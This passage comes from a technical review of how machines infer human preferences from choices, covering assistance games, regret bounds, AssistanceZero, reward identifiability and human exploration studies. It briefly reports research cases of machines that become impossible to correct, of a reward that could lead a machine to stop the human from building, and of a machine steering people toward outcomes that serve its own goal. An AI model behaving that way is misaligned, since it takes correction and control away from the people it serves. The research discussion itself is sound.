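| Cohen and colleagues | Policy is on the machine's list | At most T^(2/3) | Divergence from the human's behaviour of at most T^(2/3) | The policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Learnable policy that carries over to similar inputs | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Added risk of catastrophe of T^(−1/(2n+1)) | The policy |
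| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | As in 2024 | Fewer than in proportion to T | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), compared with the human | The policy |

Only the first machine learns preferences from the human's choices, so it can do better than its advisor by always taking the action the advisor takes most often. The second can also do better, but only because it sees the rewards. The other three copy what the human does, including any mistakes. A perfect imitator of the human who names the better arm 70% of the time would keep choosing wrongly the other 30%, while a machine that always takes that human's most frequent choice would avoid those mistakes.

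Copying has an advantage when the machine could be wrong about the reward. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm never uses the probabilities of catastrophe, so its guarantee holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Kosoy's machines can outperform the human because their lists of hypotheses include the true environment and, in the first case, also the true reward. If a list omits the truth, Kosoy's guarantee no longer applies.

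A human who is still learning would be a poor advisor for either of Kosoy's machines. Someone who has to try an action to find out whether it is fatal is not sane in Kosoy's sense, and their most frequent choice may not be the best one. Cohen and colleagues' imitator could copy such a person, because the policies on its list can depend on everything that has happened so far. But it would also copy the person's experiments and take the same risks.

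## When the human and the machine adapt to each other

In most of the results so far, the human chose without considering what the machine would learn, but people who know that a machine is learning from them often behave differently. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which people changed what they did when they believed it would bring them better recommendations. About 47% of the participants said they do this on the platforms they normally use. A machine will misread such behaviour if it treats it as a plain sign of taste, but can learn faster if it expects people to act this way.

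### Actions that also carry a message

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward function, but only the human knows it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general form. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if alone. In an assistance game, the human can also choose actions to teach the machine the reward function, and this is often worth giving up some immediate reward.

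In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The machine would infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those items are worth only 1.00, but a machine that interprets this signal correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the machine's.

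In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever neither item is worth more than 51/92, or about 0.55. At that value, both choices give the same total of 51. A human acting alone would make one of each only if the two items were worth exactly the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach led to lower regret than expert demonstrations, even though the machine still assumed it was watching an expert.

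A machine that makes this assumption can become impossible to correct, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show. A human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. The first shape needs the next block at the side. The second, an L, needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants the L and ignores the robot picks the side half the time. If the robot starts with probability b for the first shape and then sees a block at the side, its new probability is

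b / (b + (1 − b)/2).

For b = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still builds the L. A block on top would only confirm the robot's mistake, and the human has no other useful move. The same happens whenever b is below one third.

The problem disappears if a human who wants the L always builds upwards and the robot expects this. A block at the side can then only mean that the human wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a special class of games, the robot can find the best pair of strategies with one round of reasoning, in which it works out how a naive robot would interpret each action and then how a human who anticipated this would act.

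The best pair of strategies is generally hard to compute. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the computation exponentially faster by using the fact that the human knows the reward function. But even an exact solution helps only if both sides follow it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players would agree on a pair.

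### Regret for a pair of learners

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how the two can reach agreement by playing repeatedly. Each round has three steps:

1. The human learns their own preference for that round and takes an action.
2. The machine sees the action but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the preference and both actions.

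The preference can change from round to round. A policy for the human assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the machine assigns a response to each human action. Assistance regret compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned).

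The pair must learn to earn at least a fraction α of the best joint policy's reward, so α = 1 requires earning all of it.

Suppose a person wants tea or coffee each morning and puts out either a mug or a cup, and a machine then makes one of the drinks. The reward is 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. There are two perfect codes, since the mug can mean tea and the cup coffee, or the reverse. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same pair of codes in its simplest game.

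If the two players start with opposite codes, every drink is wrong. If both switch codes at the same time after each failure, their codes stay opposite, and the pair loses all 10,000 rewards in 10,000 rounds. If only the machine changes its code, it corrects its response to the mug after one mistake and its response to the cup after another, so total regret is at most 2.

A cruder learning rule can also work here, in which both players choose each action with probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) cites a 2009 proof that such players eventually settle on a one-to-one code when there are two preferences, two signals and two responses. The proof does not bound how much reward they lose before they settle.

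A human and a machine that agree on a code may still fall short of the best average reward if the human's actions also earn reward. Suppose the right drink is worth 0.8, and taking the mug is worth 0.2 because it is easier to reach. The person wants tea on 90% of mornings. If the mug means tea, the average reward is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98. If the mug means coffee, it is 0.82. Yet neither player can improve on the second code alone, because a person who wanted tea but took the mug to save effort would get coffee. They would do better without communicating: if the person always took the mug and the machine always made tea, the average would be 0.92. Under the second code, assistance regret with α = 1 is 0.16 per round, or 1,600 over 10,000 rounds, even though each player is responding optimally to the other.

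### A guarantee of 63%

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both players learning algorithms whose assistance regret grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithms, with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63). The algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of preferences, actions and rounds. If the players share a mapping from sequences of human actions to machine policies before the game, the regret falls to order √T. No pair of algorithms can achieve a lower order than √T in every game. If the human has only one possible action, for example, they cannot communicate, and the machine must learn the most common preference by trial and error.

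The 63% share is a weak standard in the drinks example. It is 0.63 × 0.98, or about 0.62 per round, so a pair that stayed with the worse code forever would easily meet it. The bounds also take many rounds to become useful. With their unstated constants set to 1, the first is better than the trivial bound for this game only after roughly 300 million rounds, and the second only after about two million.

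In a game this small, the players could compare all 16 pairs of policies and aim for the full value. Accepting the lower share allows efficient computation in large games. Suppose the human has 20 signals and the machine can cook 50 dishes, each of which satisfies some of the human's possible preferences. The machine can use at most 20 dishes, one for each signal, and the human signals for one that satisfies their preference. The pair has to find the 20 dishes that together satisfy the most preferences, out of about 47 trillion possible sets.

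This is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases in which some set of the allowed size covers everything from cases in which no such set covers more than slightly over 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner with a larger share could be used to tell these cases apart, by turning the coverage problem into an assistance game, drawing preferences at random and checking whether any of the learner's policies earned more than about 63%. Such a learner therefore cannot exist unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The proof uses games in which the human's actions earn nothing and serve only as signals, so the problem remains hard even when sending a signal does not reduce the reward.

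The algorithm reaches 63% by first solving an easier problem in which the machine can assign fractions of several dishes to each signal. Suppose that for one preference, the machine assigns 1/20 of a suitable dish to each of the 20 signals. The fractions add up to 1, so the preference counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem. The algorithm then draws one actual dish for each signal, using the fractions as probabilities. If the draws are independent, the probability that none of the 20 dishes is suitable is (19/20)^20, or about 36%, so the chance of success is about 64%. With more signals, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

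The theorem concerns the hardest large games and does not rule out better results in games with more structure. The algorithm relies on the fact that adding a dish to the menu helps less when more dishes are already on it. Real preferences may have other regularities that the algorithm doesn't use.

### A slow human and a fast machine

The two players also have to coordinate without a common planner. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human plan. The human knows all the past preferences, so they can calculate what any pair of policies would have earned. The human runs an algorithm that chooses policies for both players, then follows their own half of the plan. The machine never sees the plan and has to discover its half from the rewards.

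The proof bounds the pair's regret by adding and subtracting the reward that the plan would have earned if the machine had followed it. This splits the regret into the regret of the plan itself, known as the centralized regret, and the loss caused by the machine departing from the plan.

As long as the plan stays the same, the machine is competing with a single fixed policy. Each change of plan gives it a new target. Its loss is therefore at most its tracking regret, which is regret against a benchmark that may change a limited number of times. If the plan changes S times in T rounds, known methods keep tracking regret to order √(TS). The full bound is

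assistance regret ≤ centralized regret + tracking regret for S changes + δT,

where δ is the probability that the plan changes more than S times.

The human must therefore change the plan slowly. If they revised it in every round, S would equal T and the bound on tracking regret would be of order T, which guarantees nothing. But a human who hardly ever revised the plan would be stuck with a poor one. Limiting the plan to S changes adds about T/S to the planning algorithm's usual regret of order √T, according to the bound that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use. The table shows the tradeoff between these two sources of regret over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

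| Changes of plan | Centralized regret | Tracking regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101,000 | 3,200 | 104,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 31,600 | 33,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | no guarantee |

The T^(3/4) in the theorem comes from allowing about √T changes, or 1,000 here. The table suggests that a human who changes less often would do better. With about T^(1/3) changes, the same bounds seem to give regret of order T^(2/3).

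The planning algorithm avoids changes in two ways. In each round, it usually keeps the current plan unless the latest evidence has made that plan clearly less attractive. It also reuses the same random numbers whenever it turns fractions into a definite policy, so that the policy changes only if the fractions do.

The machine, in contrast, has to adapt quickly. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, and each algorithm always keeps some weight on every response. In an ordinary bandit, the machine can explore less as it becomes more certain. Here, a response that failed for a thousand rounds may become the right one when the human changes the plan, so the machine must remain ready to try it again.

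The shared mapping lowers regret because the human can announce each change. Before the game, the players agree on a random string of human actions that means "new plan", and on a code for the machine's possible policies. With two actions on each side and a million rounds, the string has 40 actions, and identifying the new policy takes two more. For those 42 rounds, the human acts without regard to what they want. With 1,000 changes, the announcements take up about 4% of all rounds, but the machine no longer has to find each new policy by trial and error. Like the win-stay-lose-shift player in the assistive bandit, this human helps because the machine can decode their actions.

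*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports experiments in which a fast machine benefited real people too. Twenty people used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both their own action and the hidden action of a machine with a different goal. When the machine adjusted slowly, the players settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the person nor the machine could gain by changing alone. When it adjusted fast, they moved to an outcome that was better for them, the one a person would choose if they could act first and count on the machine's best response.

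But speed alone does not put the human in charge. In another experiment, with 20 other people, the machine varied how it responded to them and adjusted its response to lower its own cost. The game moved to the outcome that was best for the machine, which left the human worse off. This would do no harm in an assistance game, where the human and the machine share one reward, but it could if the designers had given the machine the wrong reward.

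### What the theorems require

The guarantees assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose there are three preferences but only two signals, and the reward is 1 if the machine guesses the preference. An opponent who knows the pair's strategies, but not their random draws, picks the preference in each round. In hindsight, the pair could have been right at least two thirds of the time by ignoring the rarest preference.

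The pair can succeed with a given preference more than half the time only if the machine responds to some signal with that preference more than half the time. Two signals can do this for only two preferences, so the opponent picks the third. The pair is then right at most half the time, and regret grows by at least 1/6 per round. With three preferences, the pair could still earn 63% of the best value. With five preferences and four signals, however, the best policies earn at least 0.8 per round, and 63% of that is slightly more than one half, so the pair can't guarantee even 63% of the best value.

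This opponent is trying to defeat the machine, unlike a person whose tastes shift with experience, such as someone who tires of tea after drinking it every day. The proof shows that the theorems cannot cover every way in which preferences might react to the machine, but it doesn't show that learning to help such a person is impossible.

The human must also follow the prescribed algorithm. The T^(3/4) theorem allows the machine to use any algorithm with the best possible order of tracking regret, but the human has to compute joint plans and change them rarely. Some assumption about the human seems unavoidable. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy.

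The third requirement matters most for a machine that has to infer preferences from choices alone. In this game, the machine sees the shared reward after every round. It needs the human's action to learn what they want this time, but it can learn from the rewards which response suits each action. In the drinks example, a machine that never found out whether it had made the right drink could not tell which of the two codes the person was using. The theorems therefore solve a communication problem, but do not show how two players could learn to cooperate if only the human sees the reward.

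Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case in which the machine has private information of its own. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses one such case, in which the machine knows whether its proposed action is dangerous and must decide whether to ask the human.

### Helping people build houses

Algorithms without such guarantees can already handle much larger assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set one in the video game Minecraft. A human and a machine build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the score, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

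Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human and then trained the machine to respond to it. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. Most blocks the machine places before it knows the human's plan are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the machine only for its own blocks and adding an extra incentive for correct ones helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the machine might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

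The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the human's building plan from acting on it. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The machine uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose the best one. The network learns from the true plans and rewards during training, but afterwards the machine has to infer the plan for each new house from the human's actions.

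The table shows the results for houses not used in the machine's training. The first three rows use a simulated human trained to imitate people. The other rows use one that combines imitation with planning. The pretrained assistant predicts what a human would do next and acts when it is confident. The fine-tuned assistant also learned to copy an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Blocks the human placed or removed | Share of the house built by the machine |
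|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest. It could guess with little risk because a misplaced block is easy to remove.

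The study shows that a machine can infer a complicated goal while it helps, without seeing the reward at the time. But it doesn't test how two learners settle on a code, because the model of the human stayed fixed while the machine trained. It also leaves open how well such a model matches real people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes the same approach to conversation, with a language model that has a fixed way of responding playing the user. The assistant's reward is the value of the outcome to the user minus the cost of the actions taken, including questions.

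## Whether success means finding the best action or recovering the reward

Someone who orders tea every morning shows a machine what to bring them, but not how much they would mind getting coffee instead. Some researchers count the machine as successful if it finds the best action, and others only if it recovers the whole reward function. Much of the apparent disagreement about what carries over from bandit theory comes from this difference in how they define success.

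### Why behaviour does not determine a reward function

Suppose that a person always picks the drink they value more. Their rewards could be either of these:

- tea 1, coffee 0
- tea 0.51, coffee 0.49

Both lead to tea every morning, so no number of mornings can settle which is right.

When a person makes Boltzmann errors, how often they choose the worse of two options shows how close the options' values are. Noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, which give only the order, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. But this depends on the errors following the Boltzmann formula exactly.

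In tasks with several steps, some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the human makes Boltzmann errors. One can add a fictitious bonus for entering a place and subtract an equal amount, adjusted for discounting, for leaving it. This doesn't change the human's choices, so an observer can't use them to rule out the bonus.

Skalse and colleagues propose treating ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. For example, a machine that only has to bring the person's usual drink can use either of the two functions above.

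### Flaws and preferences can trade places

These examples assume that the person is trying to get what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

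Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The tea drinker may want tea and choose well, want coffee and always choose the worst option, or not care and have a planner that produces tea whatever the rewards are. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R together explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −R reverses the rewards and −p does what p would do for the opposite rewards.

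Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest one does not help here. Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds almost nothing to the program. An even simpler explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation must also include the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported by examples like this one.

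Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because a planner that minimizes the reversed reward would make the same choices there too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

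*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thought, may avoid the problem. It would rule out the reversed planner, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. Resource rationality is also an assumption about what counts as a mistake, so it supports their conclusion that the machine needs such an assumption.

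The same trade-off arises with a human who is still learning, even if the machine knows their learning rule. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a human who uses Thompson sampling but misperceives some rewards. Suppose the arms succeed 60% and 40% of the time, as in the running example, but the human notices only half of the successes. They then act exactly like an accurate observer whose arms succeed 30% and 20% of the time, so a machine would infer half the true gap. If they instead mistake every success for a failure and vice versa, they act as if the arms were swapped, and the machine cannot infer even which arm is best.

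Biechy and colleagues show that a machine can detect confirmation bias, which makes people overlook the failures of an option they believe in. The machine makes that option fail many times in a row, and an unbiased person gives up on it while a strongly biased one does not. The test can be useless for someone who instead overlooks a fixed share of successes, because they see the failures as clearly as anyone else.

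### Three measures and two kinds of human

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the measures of success directly. In each round the human takes an action and sees its reward, while the machine sees only the action and gives its current estimate of the reward function. The machine never acts, so its errors do not affect what the human learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the estimates in three ways and add up each score over all rounds:

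- Best-response distance is the reward lost by taking the action that looks best according to the estimate, which is the machine's regret if it acts on the estimate.
- The divergence between Boltzmann policies compares how often a Boltzmann-rational person would take each action under the estimated rewards and under the true ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler measure.
- Reward distance is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action.

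Suppose the true rewards of two actions are 0.6 and 0.4, and the machine always estimates them as 1 and 0. Over 10,000 rounds, its best-response distance is 0 because it correctly identifies the better action. But its reward estimates are wrong, so its divergence is about 2,800 with β = 5, and its reward distance is 4,000.

In one model, the human is no-regret. In the other, the human chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula, with a fixed β, to estimates that approach the true rewards. The table shows whether the machine can make each total grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

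| Measure | No-regret human | Boltzmann-rational human |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Possible | Open |
| Divergence between Boltzmann policies | Impossible | Open |
| Reward distance | Impossible | Possible |

The entries are the same whether the human faces a single repeated choice or moves between several situations. It also makes little difference whether the machine gives an estimate in every round or only at the end, because one kind of method can be converted into the other with a modest loss, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues show.

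### Copying the last action

The positive result for no-regret humans has a very short proof. The machine assigns a reward of 1 to the human's previous action and 0 to all others, so the action that looks best is always the previous one. In round 2 the machine loses what the human lost in round 1, in round 3 what the human lost in round 2, and so on. In round 1 it has to guess, which loses at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the human's regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the machine's best-response distance is therefore at most

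1 + f(T).

In the running example, a human who uses upper confidence bounds has a regret of about 100 after 100,000 rounds, so the machine's regret is at most about 101. But the machine only copies the human, repeating each experiment one round late, and its estimate of 1 and 0 is unrelated to the size of the rewards.

A machine that names a single action at the end can do better by picking the one the human took most often. With K actions, the human took that one in at least T/K rounds, so its gap is at most K × f(T)/T. Here that is 2 × 100/100,000, or 0.002. The worse action has a gap of 0.2, so the most common action must be the best one.

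When there are several situations, the machine copies the human's last action in the same situation, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T). This seems to require scoring the machine only on situations the human encounters. For example, if chance sends the human permanently to one of two towns, the machine learns nothing about what to do in the other town, but it could end up there if it started afresh.

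### Why reward distance fails for a no-regret human

A no-regret human may know the best action from the start and never try another. Suppose there are two actions and the human always takes the first. This behaviour has no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both 0.5. These possibilities differ by 0.5 for each action, so any estimate of an action's reward is off by at least 0.25 under one of them. The human's behaviour never changes, so the machine can't improve, and its total error in the worse case is at least 2,500 after 10,000 rounds.

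Measuring error by the divergence between Boltzmann policies fails for the same reason. With β = 5, a Boltzmann-rational person would take the first action 99% of the time if the two actions' rewards were 1 and 0, and 50% of the time if they were equal, so no single estimate gives a policy close to both.

### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann-rational human

A Boltzmann-rational human with a fixed β never stops taking poor actions, so the machine can keep learning about them. The machine calculates the share of past rounds in which the human took each action, then finds the rewards for which the Boltzmann formula would give those shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the averaging strategy. If a human with β = 5 has picked the better of two arms in 73 of 100 rounds, the estimated gap between the arms' rewards is ln(73/27)/5, or about 0.2. To estimate the rewards themselves, the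 machine also needs to know their sum. If the sum is 1, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4.

The estimates have two sources of error. The observed shares vary by chance, by an amount that shrinks as 1/√t after t rounds. They also include early choices that the human made from wrong estimates. If the human's errors add up to at most order √t, their average effect also shrinks as 1/√t. The machine's total reward distance over T rounds is then of order √T, up to logarithms, counting only from when the human has tried every action.

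The guarantee is loose. With β = 5, human errors that add up to √t, and 95% confidence, it limits the error in each arm's estimated reward after 10,000 rounds to about 0.11, which is slightly too large to ensure that the arms are ranked correctly. If the human had known the rewards from the start, the typical error would be about 0.002.

This human is not a no-regret learner, because they keep picking the worse arm 27% of the time. That loses them about 540 in reward over 10,000 rounds. As in the inverse bandit, the machine learns the size of the gap between the arms from choices that reduce the human's reward.

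The machine must also know β, because the choices depend only on β multiplied by the rewards. If the true β is 10 and the machine assumes 5, it estimates every reward gap at twice its true size. If β could be negative, the same choices could come from a human who prefers the other arm but tends to choose badly, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner. Assuming a known, positive β is the kind of normative assumption they call for.

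Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that for a single repeated choice among K actions, some method keeps the total divergence between Boltzmann policies to order β√(KT). For several situations, they conjecture order β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions. They prove that a method with low divergence also has a low best-response distance.

The two open entries in the table seem partly settled. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the true best, and the divergence is at most β²e²/2. So for any given human, the averaging strategy keeps both totals growing more slowly than T once the human has tried every action. However, its bound, unlike the conjectured ones, includes a factor of one over the smallest choice probability. With β = 50, the human picks the worse arm about once in 22,000 rounds, and this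 factor makes the bound useless for any realistic record.

### The assumption that does the work

Guo and colleagues recover reward sizes from some no-regret humans. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their machine is also given the rule the human uses to decide when to stop choosing an arm. Low regret alone doesn't guarantee that the human's choices depend on the size of the gaps between the arms' rewards, as the explore-then-commit strategy shows.

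The same difference appears in games. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player who tries to steer an opponent without knowing the opponent's payoffs. If the player knows only that the opponent is no-regret, no strategy works for every such opponent, even when there are just two possible sets of payoffs. But a player who knows enough about how the opponent updates its choices can learn the payoffs and steer the opponent.

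An observer can infer the size of preferences from low regret if they know what the alternatives would have cost. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer how much a click is worth to advertisers in online auctions this way, assuming only that the advertisers are no-regret learners. Suppose a higher bid would have won an advertiser 50 more clicks for $75 more, and a lower bid would have lost 40 clicks and saved $20. If the advertiser has no regret about passing up either bid, a click must be worth between $0.50 and $1.50 to them. If they may have up to $10 of regret, the range widens to $0.25 to $1.70.

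*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that when a learner has smaller regret, fewer possible values are consistent with its choices. In the inverse bandit, by contrast, it was harder to infer rewards from better learners, because gaining information about the arms meant incurring regret. In the auction, the observer already knows what every bid would have won and only has to infer how the advertiser weighs clicks against money.

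A machine can measure differences in reward by paying people. In the running example, it could raise the payment for the worse arm until the human switches, which should happen at 0.2. But a no-regret human responds to the whole history of payments, so they may switch late. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this by having the machine repeatedly shift payments away from the actions the human favours. Over time, the average payments cancel the differences in reward, so the average payment for the worse arm ends up 0.2 higher than for the better one.

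This method works for any human whose regret stays low however the payments change. The number of rounds it needs to learn the rewards to within ε is proportional to 1/ε². For a single person with M actions, *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the order from M³/ε² to M/ε². With ten actions and a precision of 0.01, and ignoring constants, the number of rounds falls from ten million to 100,000.

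The impossibility result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore applies to a machine that only watches. Paying people also requires a stronger assumption about them, because someone who settles permanently on one action and ignores the payments would no longer have low regret.

### When the best action is enough

If the machine only has to take over a choice among the same options, identifying the best action is enough. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for tasks with many steps. Most kinds of data leave some ambiguity about the reward, but this rarely matters if the machine will act optimally in the same environment. The exception is a perfect ranking of outcomes that doesn't include how strongly each is preferred, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if we know only that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can't tell whether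 they would give up a certain coffee for an even chance of tea or water.

When the favourite costs more than the alternatives, the machine must learn how much more the person values it. Suppose tea is worth 1 and its price rises to 0.5 more than coffee's, measured in units of reward. If coffee is worth 0.9, the machine should switch to coffee, and if coffee is worth 0.1, it should stay with tea. A machine that has learned only that tea is the favourite can't distinguish these cases, so whichever drink it settles on, it loses 0.4 per round in one of them, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

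When the menu of items changes, the machine must learn something about how the human weighs the items' attributes, but it can have finite regret without ever recovering the weights. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) studies agents who are themselves learning, and it also measures the machine's success by regret, calculated using the agent's own values. An earlier paper on such agents instead measured how accurately the machine could recover the set of values consistent with their behaviour.

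The most demanding use of an inferred reward is in a new environment, where the same actions have different consequences. Suppose a shortcut leads to a park half the time and to a traffic jam otherwise, and a driver treats it as worth 0.5 on average. The driver's choices are consistent with valuing the park at 1 and the jam at 0, or the reverse. If a new road layout makes the shortcut lead to the park 90% of the time, the shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the estimated value of an action can be wrong by any amount wherever its consequences have changed. Their proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, so this particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the action.

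More data from the same environment won't fix such errors, but data from a different one can. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first leaves the reward ambiguous in the second, while feedback in the second gives a reward that works in both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the machine choose the environments in which it watches an expert, and bounds the number of demonstrations it needs to learn a reward that transfers. Here the machine explores environments instead of arms, to learn the reward function rather than to find the best action sooner.

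## Whether real people explore as the theorems assume

Every method of inferring preferences from a learner's choices assumes something about how the learner explores. It might assume that the learner keeps confidence intervals of a known width, chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β, or favours the arm with the best average so far. Psychologists have tested rules like these on people for about twenty years. They set the rewards and record every choice, so they can check which rule best predicts what people do.

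### Exploring by value or by uncertainty

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, had 14 people choose repeatedly among four slot machines while in a brain scanner. The average payoffs drifted at random, so there was always a reason to check the other machines. The experimenters compared three rules, all of which assume that people keep an estimate of each machine's payoff. Epsilon-greedy explores by choosing machines at random. The Boltzmann formula, applied to the estimates, favours trying machines that seem nearly as good as the best. The most elaborate rule adds a bonus for machines whose payoffs are uncertain, as upper confidence bounds do.

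The Boltzmann formula fitted the choices much better than epsilon-greedy, and adding the bonus did not improve the fit. In 1,515 of 4,161 choices (36%), people chose a machine other than the one they seemed to rate highest. Some of these could be slips, but 11 of the 14 people said afterwards that they had sometimes tried a machine to find out what it paid. Part of the frontal cortex was also more active during these choices, which Daw and colleagues take as a sign that people were overriding a tendency to exploit.

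These results weaken the case for the inverse bandit, whose estimators infer the gap between arms from the width of the human's confidence intervals. They are more favorable to the forced exploration of Chan and colleagues, which only needs the human to suggest the arm with the highest average so far most often. But its proof requires the human's estimates to settle. People sensibly give recent payoffs more weight when payoffs drift, and someone who did the same with fixed arms would never settle on an estimate.

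Later experiments did find that uncertainty affects people's choices in two ways. In directed exploration, people prefer the option they know less about. In random exploration, their choices become less predictable when they are less sure of the options overall, as in Thompson sampling. If one arm seems better by 0.2, Thompson sampling picks it 84% of the time when the uncertainty about the difference is also 0.2, but only 60% of the time when the uncertainty is 0.8.

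Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 236 people three standard tasks. One was Daw's task, and another was Gershman's two-armed bandit, played in rounds of ten choices. In the third, the horizon task, people made four forced choices and then either one or six free ones, so new information was useful only in the longer version. The table shows how people treated uncertain options and whether seeking them out would have raised their rewards.

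| Task | What people did | Would seeking uncertain options have paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Four drifting arms | Avoided uncertain options | Yes, strongly |
| Two arms, ten choices | Sought them slightly overall, but avoided them after about five choices | Slightly |
| Horizon task, six free choices | Were close to indifferent on the first free choice | No |

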